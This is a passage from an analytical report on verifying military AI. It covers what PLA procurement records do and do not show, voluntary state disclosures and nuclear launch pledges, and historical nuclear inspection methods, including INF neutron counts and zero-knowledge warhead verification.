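The best-known number from *Harnessed Lightning* has a related problem. Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI by applying AI's 1.9 percent share of contracts to an equipment budget of about $86 billion. But that share counts every contract equally, and the public contracts ranged from toilet seats to complete combat drones. If the average AI contract cost half as much as the average contract for other things, the estimate would be about $0.8 billion. If it cost twice as much, the estimate would be about $3.2 billion. The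 paper calls $1.6 billion a floor because the contracts leave out research spending and classified projects. Those omissions are good reason to think the true figure is higher than the public contracts suggest, but $1.6 billion is better read as a rough guess than as a minimum.

The absence of classified contracts may also distort the findings about suppliers. State-owned companies still dominate major weapons projects, which rarely appear in public notices, so small private firms probably look more important in the public records than they are.

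### From a contract to a working system

An award notice shows that a supplier agreed to provide something, but the supplier may deliver late or deliver something that doesn't work. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), a copy of an article from The Diplomat, describes a February 2026 notice in which the PLA banned a company with 266 employees from military contracts for a year for submitting false bidding documents. The article calls such violations common. A company that exaggerates to win a contract may also exaggerate to its customer later.

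Requests for proposals are weaker evidence still, because nobody may have supplied what the unit asked for. Probasco and colleagues are careful to say that they have no information on how well the systems perform in tests or operations. Journalists are often less careful. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on Chinese AI. A news article about it, *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), states that the PLA is "actively using" the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen for cyber training. The purchasing records the article describes show that the military sought servers able to run these models for a command system. A request for servers doesn't establish that the PLA is using the models, though it may well be, since anyone can download versions of both.

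Researchers usually need evidence beyond purchasing records to show that a system is in service. McFaul and colleagues report that the PLA Rocket Force bought the TB-001, a combat drone, from the private company Sichuan Tengden and has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Other countries' armed forces can see a drone that flies near their territory, but not decision-support software on an isolated network.

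It is even harder to learn from purchasing records how officers use a system. iFlytek Digital won a contract for an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System", which could be anything from a searchable archive to a program that recommends targets. Suppose Israel had published an award notice for Lavender, the database or scoring system at the centre of the leaks about Gaza. Outsiders would have known the supplier and perhaps the price, but not how long officers spent on each name or how often the software was wrong.

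### China's stated position

China's leaders say openly that they want military AI. At the Communist Party's 2017 congress, Xi Jinping urged the PLA to speed up "intelligentization", its term for adopting AI and other advanced technology, according to a CSET study of Chinese military writing. The term first appeared in China's 2015 defence white paper, a public statement of military policy. By the 2019 white paper, it was a guiding idea alongside the older goals of mechanisation and networked information systems.

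China's statements on human control are more cautious. The PLA's official newspaper has insisted for years that AI can't replace commanders, although *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) calls this a promise the newspaper may no longer be able to keep. The government also says it opposes lethal autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, it said one of their basic characteristics is that nobody can stop them once they have started. A missile that picks its own target but has an abort button might fall outside this definition.

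PLA researchers don't all agree about fully autonomous weapons. Three of them warned in 2021 that such weapons would seriously challenge international humanitarian law. But a military university has a laboratory for automated target recognition, and Fedasiuk and colleagues consider it one of the key institutions behind China's work on these weapons.

The PLA's purchasing notices are more informative than its white papers. Officials mark each notice as public, confidential or secret, and sometimes replace a few words of a public one with a row of Xs. Bidders learn roughly what they need to make an offer. The defence budget is less informative. When Fedasiuk and colleagues wrote in 2021, China had published a total budget of $209 billion for that year, but the latest detailed breakdown was from 2017. These disclosures do not commit the PLA to telling outsiders how it uses AI, so researchers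 have no promise to hold it to.

### Losing sources after publication

In spring 2023, foreign researchers began to lose access to Chinese databases. On 1 April, the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) cut off foreign users from some of its collections, including theses and conference papers, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’*. The portal is estimated to hold more than 90 percent of the scholarly work published in China. Schneider and Zhang (2023) described similar trouble with Qichacha, which sells company records, and Wind, which sells economic data. These restrictions affected the papers and company records that researchers combine with purchasing notices.

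That May, The Wall Street Journal reported that American think tanks had helped prompt the restrictions by alarming officials in Beijing. According to Taipei Times (2023), one study that caught the officials' attention was CSET's "Silicon Twist", from June 2022. "Silicon Twist" used thousands of purchasing records to examine how the PLA obtains American-designed AI chips, and suggested ways for Washington to stop it.

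The evidence that the studies caused the restrictions is limited. CSET's spokeswoman said the organisation had no insight into what triggered them, according to BNN Bloomberg. The Journal described the restrictions as part of a wider campaign to control how the world sees China, which might have closed the databases anyway. Still, the timing fits, and a government could reasonably object to a study that uses its own records to argue for sanctions against it, so the studies probably hastened the decision more than they caused it.

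The loss of access did only partial damage to this research. Researchers said in The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) that they had managed to carry on, and CSET called the loss dismaying but said it wouldn't stop its work. CSET later collected thousands of military purchasing notices from 2023 and 2024. By February 2026, however, the requests that Probasco and colleagues had studied were no longer online. Officials may have removed them because of foreign researchers or because bidding had closed.

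CSET has become more guarded about its sources. After its 2021 study, it posted all 343 notices online as *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, having removed contact details and anything that revealed which website they came from. Anyone could recheck the labels and decide whether a particular drone contract was really about AI. In 2026, Probasco and colleagues quoted requests without citing them because the documents were offline and sensitive. They invited readers with questions to contact them, and readers can't check a quotation without doing so.

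Naming a source helps others catch mistakes, but it also tells Chinese officials what to take down. Withholding it may keep the source open for the next study, but readers then have to trust a translation of a document they can't see. The choice matters more when the findings support a policy, because readers have more reason to demand the evidence and Beijing has more reason to hide it. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which CSET published in April 2026, drew on the same kind of PLA records for its policy argument.

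There are partial solutions. A second research team could recheck a random sample of, say, 200 documents in confidence and publish only how often it disagreed with the first. CSET could also publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each document on the day it's collected. If the document later became public, anyone could confirm that nobody had altered it since, but not that it was genuine to begin with.

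Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes such specific requests partly to attract companies that have never worked with it. These companies have to see a notice to bid on it. But researchers could still lose access, because the PLA could reach Chinese companies while putting its notices behind a login for registered Chinese businesses.

When CNKI announced its restrictions, a scholar named Jaros told the South China Morning Post, in *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily*, that foreign observers tend to assume the worst about China when they lack detailed information. Purchasing records can counter that tendency. The small budgets and short deadlines in the requests from 2023 and 2024 are some of the best public evidence that much of the PLA's AI was still experimental.

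## What states disclose by choice: declarations, UN submissions and nuclear pledges

Foreign researchers could read the PLA's purchasing notices because the PLA needed Chinese companies to bid. Governments also voluntarily disclose information about their military AI by endorsing declarations, answering questions from the United Nations and making promises at summits. Diplomats call such exchanges confidence-building measures and hope they will reduce mistrust between armed forces without limiting anyone's weapons. Outsiders usually cannot check whether this information is true.

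### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States announced a political declaration on military AI at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. The final text, archived by AGORA as *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), lists ten measures that states "should" take, none of them legally binding. They include legal reviews, rigorous testing, training for users, and a way to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

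Under the sixth measure, the way a state builds military AI, including the data it uses and the records it keeps, should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". The word "their" limits this to internal transparency. Japan endorsed the declaration, so Japanese defence auditors should be able to examine Japan's targeting software, but the measure gives no such access to an ally, a member of parliament or a newspaper.

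In one small part of the declaration, endorsing states promise to make their commitment public and to release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying out the measures. Each state decides what is appropriate, so a ministry could arguably comply by publishing a short web page stating that its lawyers review new weapons.

By 1 November 2023, 32 states had endorsed the declaration, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. A U.S. State Department (2023) list released that month includes Germany, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, as well as countries with tiny armed forces, such as Malawi and San Marino. By March 2024 the total had reached 54, counting the United States. Neither China nor Russia joined.

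That month, delegates from 60 countries, 14 of them observers, met near Washington and set up three working groups, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The United States and Bahrain led the group on technical assurance, Austria led the one on oversight, and Canada and Portugal led the one on accountability, which covered training and the "transparent and auditable" documentation. The accountability group was the most likely to produce something technical researchers could use, such as a standard form for recording what a military knows about a model.

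In January 2025, Marijan still described best practices and templates as things the accountability group could contribute. The US administration changed that month, and *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, reports that the process then stopped. The group had existed for about ten months. Governments held these discussions behind closed doors, so outsiders can't easily tell how far the group got.

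The United States is a good test of what an endorsement means, since it wrote the text. An Air Force respondent told GAO about opaque contractor models, which are more or less what the sixth measure should prevent. The public learned about the problem through an audit that a Senate committee had requested, a much less comfortable process for the Pentagon than choosing what "appropriate information" to release.

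### What states told the United Nations

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons, which have their own negotiations. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) contains replies from 31 of the UN's 193 member states. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states replied, including China, Russia and Israel. The United States and North Korea had not replied by the April 2025 cut-off, two months after the UN wrote to governments.

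In 2024, 73 states replied to a similar UN exercise on autonomous weapons. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) take the difference as a sign that states have more capacity to address autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them. Some governments may also have preferred not to discuss software that their officers already use.

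The UN's summary of the replies covers uses including intelligence, cyber defence, logistics, maintenance, training and support for commanders' decisions. Several states described applications already in service. The risks they raised include excessive trust in AI, poor testing and errors in selecting targets. States also said that their use of military AI complies with international law. The summary doesn't attribute particular uses to particular states, and it contains no system names, error rates or accounts of accidents. In its reply, Argentina lists logistics, intelligence processing, cyber defence and training among its priorities, but doesn't state which of these its forces have adopted.

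These gaps are partly due to what the UN asked. It requested views on opportunities and challenges, so a government could answer fully without disclosing any facts about its own systems. If the UN had asked how many AI systems each state had tested in the past year and who had reviewed the results, most governments would probably have declined to answer, but readers could at least have seen which ones declined.

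Governments gave more practical detail in smaller meetings. In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina summarises five regional consultations that her employer, the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, facilitated in 2025. Participants described "smart camps" for soldiers and peacekeepers, AI-assisted surveillance at sea, and uncrewed vehicles that protect underwater infrastructure. One state had created a unit in its armed forces to ensure that military AI complies with the laws of war, and another had a national framework for evaluating whether defence AI is trustworthy. Participants saw value in sharing success stories like these, partly to build confidence.

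Afina mostly doesn't name the states, which limits how much confidence her account can build. The other delegates know which country has the compliance unit, but a neighbouring government that wasn't in the room doesn't, and a researcher can't ask the unit what it has found. The success stories also involve relatively harmless uses of military AI, and none of them is about choosing targets.

Many governments may have little to disclose about how their systems work. Most of the states at these consultations expected to buy military AI from abroad. A buyer can publish its own rules for using a system, but it can't explain how the model was trained unless the supplier tells it. Participants therefore wanted developers to share their knowledge as part of a sale.

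In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal discussions on military AI. The United States, which had supported the previous year's resolution, voted against this one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. According to Just Security, the Trump administration warned that the new resolution risked starting down the path to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI and over American forces. This was a strong reaction to a resolution that in practice only set up a meeting. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the meeting took place in Geneva in June 2026 and was the first of its kind under UN auspices.

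### The 2026 summit in A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which companies and academics also attend. The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 states present signed the final document that week. Others joined afterwards, and the Spanish government's official list, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names. More than 60 countries had endorsed the text from the 2024 summit.

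The United States and China both declined to endorse the text, making it the first REAIM text without the support of either, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school. Both had endorsed the 2023 text, and the United States had also endorsed the 2024 text. Russia, India and Israel aren't on Spain's list of endorsing states either. The only nuclear-armed states on it are France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom.

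A government may decline to sign a document without objecting to its contents. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, from the American think tank CFR, suggests that countries unsure of their future relations with Washington and Beijing found it hard to sign principles that the great powers might oppose.

*Pathways to Action*, adopted at REAIM, is more specific than the Political Declaration about what governments might exchange. It recommends that each military keep audit trails and have a mechanism for reporting incidents. It also suggests that states share methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, hold joint exercises, visit each other's facilities or centres of excellence, and arrange ways to communicate in a crisis. All of this is voluntary, and the sharing and visits must be consistent with national security. There is no timetable, and no one is required to receive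 or read what states share. An expert commission set up by the first summit had recommended a permanent dialogue mechanism, which might have received and read these disclosures, but the governments left it out.

### Proposals for exchanging information

Marijan discusses a 2015 suggestion by SIPRI that governments at the UN talks on autonomous weapons share information on their standards and procedures for deploying weapons, and on the degree and type of human control in various systems.

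Procedures are fairly safe to share. If an army reveals that a lawyer and a test engineer must both approve a new weapon, an enemy learns nothing about how to defeat the weapon. Details of human control are more sensitive. Suppose a navy discloses that a ship's gun fires automatically at anything approaching faster than a certain speed. Neighbouring countries can warn their pilots to keep away, but an enemy now knows how to make the gun waste its ammunition on cheap drones. The navy could avoid most of this risk by disclosing only that the gun has an automatic mode and that the captain must switch it on.

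Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, proposed that states be more open about how they test and evaluate military AI. A ministry could safely announce that it tests image-recognition software in every climate where it will operate, tries to fool it with decoys, and repeats the tests after each major update. Publishing the scores would be riskier, because an enemy who knew the software was 95 percent accurate in clear weather but 60 percent accurate in fog would attack in fog. Sharing a good testing process also serves a government's own interests. A rival's badly tested weapon could start a fight that neither side wants, so both sides are safer if the rival copies the tests. The United States had a similar motive when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations.

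Horowitz and Scharre also suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vehicles, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies about behaviour at sea. States would exchange rules of conduct, such as how far a robotic boat keeps from other ships. Compliance would be easier to check than with most of the other ideas, because a navy can see whether the boat kept its distance without knowing anything about its software.

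Marijan's framework combines practices inside each military with exchanges between governments. Developers would document their data and the conditions they had considered. A reconnaissance system that had worked well in Ukraine would need a new certification before being used in a desert. Dedicated teams would then monitor it in the field, and suppliers would have to disclose known limitations and biases. She also wants governments to agree on binding limits on the most dangerous uses and to exchange policies, some technical information, and templates for tracking whether a system stays understandable and predictable.

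Marijan doesn't expect states to share how they carry out certification. But a blank template can be safe to publish even when the completed version isn't, because it shows which questions an army asks about its software without revealing what is wrong with the software. An aircraft safety engineer could read the template and notice, for instance, that nobody has to retest a system after an update. She hopes openness will bring in this kind of advice from other safety-critical fields.

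Some nuclear-armed states have set a precedent for sharing more than procedures by disclosing how many delivery systems they have and roughly how many warheads. These numbers change slowly, so last year's figure is still useful. But developers can change what an AI system does overnight with a software update, so a description of it may soon be out of date. Descriptions of testing rules and review procedures should stay accurate for longer.

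### Promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement appeared in the two governments' accounts of the meeting, not in a treaty. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the REAIM summit's text, mainly because of its language on human involvement in nuclear weapons decisions, according to Just Security. China was evidently willing to accept the idea in a statement with the United States, but not in the summit's wording.

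Other nuclear-armed states have also been selective about where they make this commitment. In 2025, Mexico introduced a UN resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command systems, and every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. RSIS attributes such resistance to states being reluctant to accept any conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. The A Coruña text also omits the expert commission's proposal for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear use.

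Presidents Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks recorded the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control".

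These descriptions don't match very well. Someone who presses a button to confirm a recommendation has taken part in a decision, but hardly controls it. Bessent's version is also much broader than the Lima statement because it covers all military decisions, not only nuclear ones. Taken literally, it would rule out weapons that choose their own targets. The Pentagon had spent months resisting a contract with Anthropic that banned lethal autonomous warfare, so Bessent was probably describing something looser. Without a text, the two governments could disagree in good faith about what they had promised.

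Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The first step would be to specify which actions humans must carry out. A nuclear launch in response to an attack has several stages: satellites detect heat, software interprets it as missiles, officers brief the leader, the leader decides, and crews carry out the order. The Lima statement covers the leader's decision, but AI could still interpret the satellite data and write the briefing. Errors in interpreting the data can be dangerous. In 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

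Some nuclear-armed states have made a broader commitment, according to the UN report, to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" seems to cover the warnings and briefings that precede a decision. But an inspector could not find a violation until someone defined "critical".

A checkable rule might require two people to each enter a code before a launch order can leave the command post, and forbid giving any software access to either code. If every order has to pass through one device, inspectors could examine the device, watch a demonstration, and look for ways around it. Confirming that the warning system contains no AI would be much harder, because inspectors would have to search all of it. They would also need assurance that the equipment they saw was the equipment in use, and that nobody would change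 it after they left.

The two-code rule could still leave people approving whatever the software recommends, as the officers who described Lavender said they had done. To test for this, each side could run exercises with planted false alarms and report how often crews rejected them. If inspectors chose which alarms to plant and crews rejected 95 out of 100, that would be decent evidence that the crews were exercising judgement. But crews who know they are in an exercise may be more careful than they would be on a real night shift.

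The main obstacle is that nuclear command may be the subject least suited to openness. An enemy planning a surprise attack would want to know how many people can authorise a launch, how many minutes they need, and which communication links they rely on. A state might let inspectors examine the device that accepts the launch codes, but it would have good reason to hide almost everything connected to it.

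### Whether unchecked statements are worth having

The case against relying on unverified disclosure is that a government with something to hide can make the same statements as any other. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a country's officers properly review every target its software recommends, and the country then declares that it uses AI responsibly. If 95 percent of countries with proper reviews would declare this, and so would 90 percent of those without, the analyst should raise the estimate to only about 51 percent. These figures are invented, but most declarations are so general that the real difference between the two groups is probably also small.

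Disclosure can also mislead. Governments choose which examples to present, so someone reading their success stories might conclude that militaries use AI mostly for logistics and patrolling the sea. Marijan cites the political scientist James Marquardt, who argues that powerful countries pursue transparency for their own strategic purposes. A declaration may give a government an excuse to delay binding rules, and Marijan insists that transparency can only supplement regulation.

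Unverified statements can still be useful if they are specific enough for someone to contradict. Suppose the same country publishes its review procedure, including who signs and how long they must spend. A government that ignores its own procedure is less likely to publish it, because an auditor or a disgruntled officer could embarrass it. If 60 percent of countries with proper reviews would publish such a procedure, but only 20 percent of those without, publication should raise the analyst's estimate that the country conducts proper reviews from 50 to 75 percent. A failure to publish would lower it to 33 percent.

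Published principles also give domestic overseers a standard to measure against. GAO used the Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets this way five years after the department adopted them, although no foreign inspector had verified that the department followed them.

Some disclosures are useful even if they are false. A small country that buys drone software could use a Dutch testing checklist to find faults in it, even if the Dutch army doesn't follow the checklist. Since most states in UNIDIR's consultations expected to be buyers, this may be the largest practical benefit of voluntary exchange, and sharing a checklist requires very little from the country that does it.

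The case for disclosure seems stronger for procedures and checklists than for broad assurances. A general promise about nuclear launches is closer to a broad assurance, and it would be reckless for another government to reduce its precautions because of one. The promise might still have some effect inside the country that makes it. An engineer who is told to connect a model to a launch system could object that the president has promised to keep humans in control. The engineer could have cited an official statement after Lima, but after Shenzhen an American engineer would have had to quote the treasury secretary.

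## Inspecting nuclear warheads without revealing their design

In the summer of 1989, American inspectors visited two Soviet missile bases to record the radiation coming from nuclear warheads. Neither government intended to share its warhead designs, which are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. The visits went ahead because negotiators had found a measurement that let inspectors answer one question about a missile while learning little else. Anyone who wants to check compliance with a rule on military AI needs a similar method, and nuclear inspectors have worked on the problem for much longer.

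### When inspections are too weak or too revealing

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals don't agree to stop arming, since they could usually keep the same balance of power for less money. The obstacle is the transparency–security trade-off. A state can prove that it isn't secretly cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but the inspectors may also see weak points in a base's defences, which their government could exploit in a war.

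In their model, one state could arm and another monitors it. Let τ be the chance that the monitor notices an attempt to cheat in a given period. Cheating costs k and has a probability λ of producing a new weapon in that period. Compared with a collapse of the deal, the weapon is worth G to the cheater. The monitor can offer concessions worth up to S, and it withdraws them if it detects the cheating or if the weapon appears. Leaving aside a discount for future payoffs, the monitor can expect compliance only if

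[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is a cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. Suppose λ is 0.2, G is 60, k is 2 and S is 20. The expected gain is 10 and the expected loss is 4 + 16τ, so the chance of detection has to be at least 37.5 percent. If the weapon were worth more, with G at 80, the minimum would be 62.5 percent. A ban on nuclear weapons therefore needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few secret weapons are worth more when nobody else is supposed to have any.

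If spies and satellites can provide the minimum transparency a deal needs, the two states can make one without inspections. Otherwise the arming state has to open up, but only to a point. Beyond that maximum, the monitor would do better to exploit what it has learned, by attacking or building its own weapons, than to keep the deal. No settlement can satisfy both states if the value the monitor could expect from a conflict with a state it has just inspected, plus the value that state could expect from expelling the inspectors and arming, is more than the total value of peace.

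A deal with inspections is therefore possible only when the minimum is no higher than the maximum. In the example with a minimum of 37.5 percent, a state that can safely allow a 60 percent chance of detection can make a deal, but one that can safely allow only 30 percent can't, even if both sides would prefer a deal to an arms race.

The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. That is a good reason to work on inspection methods, though real governments also have to agree on how much detection is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake,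 but no seismologist had calculated either number. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq is the most striking of Coe and Vaynman's historical cases. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, which senior American officials took as a sign of guilt. But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

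Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about Iraq's motives is better supported than the claim about the war. A government that wanted Saddam gone might have invaded anyway, and Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have dealt with this, as the Allies had shown when they supervised Germany's disarmament. Britain refused to accept inspections, partly because its stocks of war material had run down. A minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France,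 which was relying on a British guarantee against German attack.

During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in the 1970s after satellites made missile silos easy to count. Satellites couldn't reliably track smaller missiles on trucks, so a ban on those needed inspectors. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". They later realised they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to American stealth technology. The two sides reached agreement only after narrowing the inspections.

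Coe and Vaynman rely heavily on what officials wrote at the time, which makes it less likely that they inferred a severe trade-off just from the failure of talks. They also report that these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure covers all spending on the races, whether or not the trade-off caused it.

### Why some technologies are harder to control

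Daley also draws on later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies. Inspectors need to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is deeply integrated into the armed forces and the economy.

Nuclear power is hard to distinguish from a weapons programme because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear facilities are fairly isolated, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about the country's tanks. Battleships are easy to recognise, but shipyards contain many other secrets. Biotechnology is difficult in both respects. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing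 inspection system, although Daley notes that ordinary political disputes also contributed to this.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the same position as biotechnology. Software that picks out vehicles in drone video may look much like software that counts cars in a car park, and an inspector who examined the drone software closely could also learn about the drone's cameras and the army's priorities. This is a strong argument against a general limit on military AI, but a weaker one against a rule about one isolated device.

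### Counting warheads from outside the canister

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20, which was carried by truck. The SS-25, with a range of 10,500 kilometres, remained legal. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and according to FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a history of the inspections, American negotiators feared that a sealed SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. Fujimoto and Benz call the two missiles externally identical, which overstates their similarity. Inspectors at the missile factory were also supposed to measure the length and diameter of the missile's second stage, which would not have helped tell the missiles apart if they had the same dimensions.

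The negotiators used the fact that an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one. Warheads give off neutrons that pass through the canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. The two governments set out the procedure in their December 1989 *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*.

To establish benchmarks, the Soviet side first presented nine canisters of each type, and the Americans chose two of each. The teams took readings at 57 points, half a metre apart, on a grid below the canister, and at further points above and beside it. The Americans then chose one canister of each type for the Soviets to open, to confirm that it held the right missile.

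In later inspections, the team measured up to 14 of these points on each canister. The missile passed if every reading was within 50 percent of the SS-25 benchmark for that point. If any reading fell outside that range, the Soviets had to open the canister. They also had to open one canister of the inspectors' choice at each site, even if all of them had passed.

A margin of 50 percent is enough to tell one warhead from three. It is too wide to detect a small change to a single warhead, but the treaty didn't require that. The wide margin also suited the Soviets because inspectors needed only a few rough readings. The readings still gave the Americans a coarse map of the neutrons around a Soviet warhead, because both governments kept signed copies of the benchmarks.

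American inspectors could X-ray large canisters leaving the missile factory in Votkinsk by rail, but only over the missile's second stage and a short margin at each end. The Soviets could shield the rest of the missile, and they placed radiation detectors on the railcar to check where the beam had gone. If the image showed too much, the inspectors had to erase it and start again.

The Soviets also had to trust the American neutron detectors, which might have recorded more than they displayed. The Americans therefore brought three detectors. The Soviets chose one to buy and had 30 days to examine it before deciding whether to allow the model. If only one of the three had contained a hidden spying device, the Soviets would have had a one in three chance of choosing that detector to examine.

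Sandia National Laboratories, which designed this equipment, later built a new version for New START, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026. Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* explains that inspectors used the new detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. This check requires even less information than counting warheads, since inspectors only need to know whether there are more neutrons than usual.

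### Information barriers

These treaties mostly dealt with missiles, bombers and submarines, which are large and easy to count. A future treaty might also cover warheads in storage, and inspectors would need to know whether a sealed container held a real warhead or a fake. Someone could build a fake that emits roughly the right radiation, so counting a few neutrons isn't enough. A measurement detailed enough to expose a good fake would also reveal the warhead's design.

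One solution is an information barrier, which is equipment or a procedure that measures the secret object but shows the inspector only whether it passes. A simple version is a box that records the warhead's radiation, compares it with stored data from a genuine warhead, turns on a green or red light, and then erases the measurement.

Both sides have to trust the same box. The host worries that it might secretly store or transmit the measurement, and the inspector worries that the host might have rigged it to pass any object. If the host supplies the box, the inspector will want to take it apart afterwards, but by then it has held secret data and the host won't let it go. If the inspector supplies it, the host has to trust that it won't leak the data. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, argues that such information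 barriers make inspection systems much more complex and may reduce confidence in the results.

### The zero-knowledge method

An alternative is never to record the secret design information. The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The best-known version is *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in Nature in 2014, but an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), had already described the steps in detail.

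The method compares a test item with a reference item by sending a beam of neutrons through each. Behind the items are detectors without electronics, in which neutrons leave bubbles that people can count afterwards. An inspection might go like this:

1. The inspectors choose a warhead from a deployed missile as the reference. The host puts it and the test item in sealed containers.
2. Both sides agree on a total, say 1,000 bubbles. This is about what a detector would record with nothing in the beam.
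3. An inspector announces which way the containers should face and where she wants the detectors.
4. The host knows the design, so it can work out that a genuine warhead will let through enough neutrons for about 300 bubbles at one of these positions. It prepares two detectors that already contain about 700 bubbles each and covers them so that nobody can count.
5. The inspector decides which detector to use on the reference and which to use on the test item.
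6. After the beam has passed through both items, the inspector counts about 1,000 bubbles in each detector.

At a position where the warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 800 bubbles, the host would preload 200, so the inspector would again count about 1,000. She would learn nothing about the design, because she already knew to expect that number.

Suppose the test item is a fake that lets through 400 instead of 300. With a preload of 700, its detector reads about 1,100. The host could try to hide this by preloading 600 for the fake and 700 for the reference, but it doesn't control which detector is used for which item. If the inspector swaps them, the fake reads 1,100 and the reference reads 900. The host has a 50 percent chance of going undetected once and about a 3 percent chance of doing so five times in a row. Slides by Glaser (2015) give the inspector's confidence after five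 rounds as 95 percent.

The preloads also have to be random. Neutron counts vary by chance, and their variance (the square of the typical deviation) equals their average, so a count that averages 300 typically deviates by about 17. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles every time, the totals would average 1,000 but would deviate by only about 17. An inspector could square this deviation and infer that about 300 of the bubbles came from neutrons that passed through the warhead, which is the number the preload was meant to hide.

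The host therefore has to draw each preload at random from the same kind of distribution, with an average of 700. The two variances add up to 1,000, so the total typically deviates from its average by about 32. The deviation would be the same if the warhead measurement had contributed 800 bubbles and the preload 200, so neither the average nor the spread reveals how much of the total came from each.

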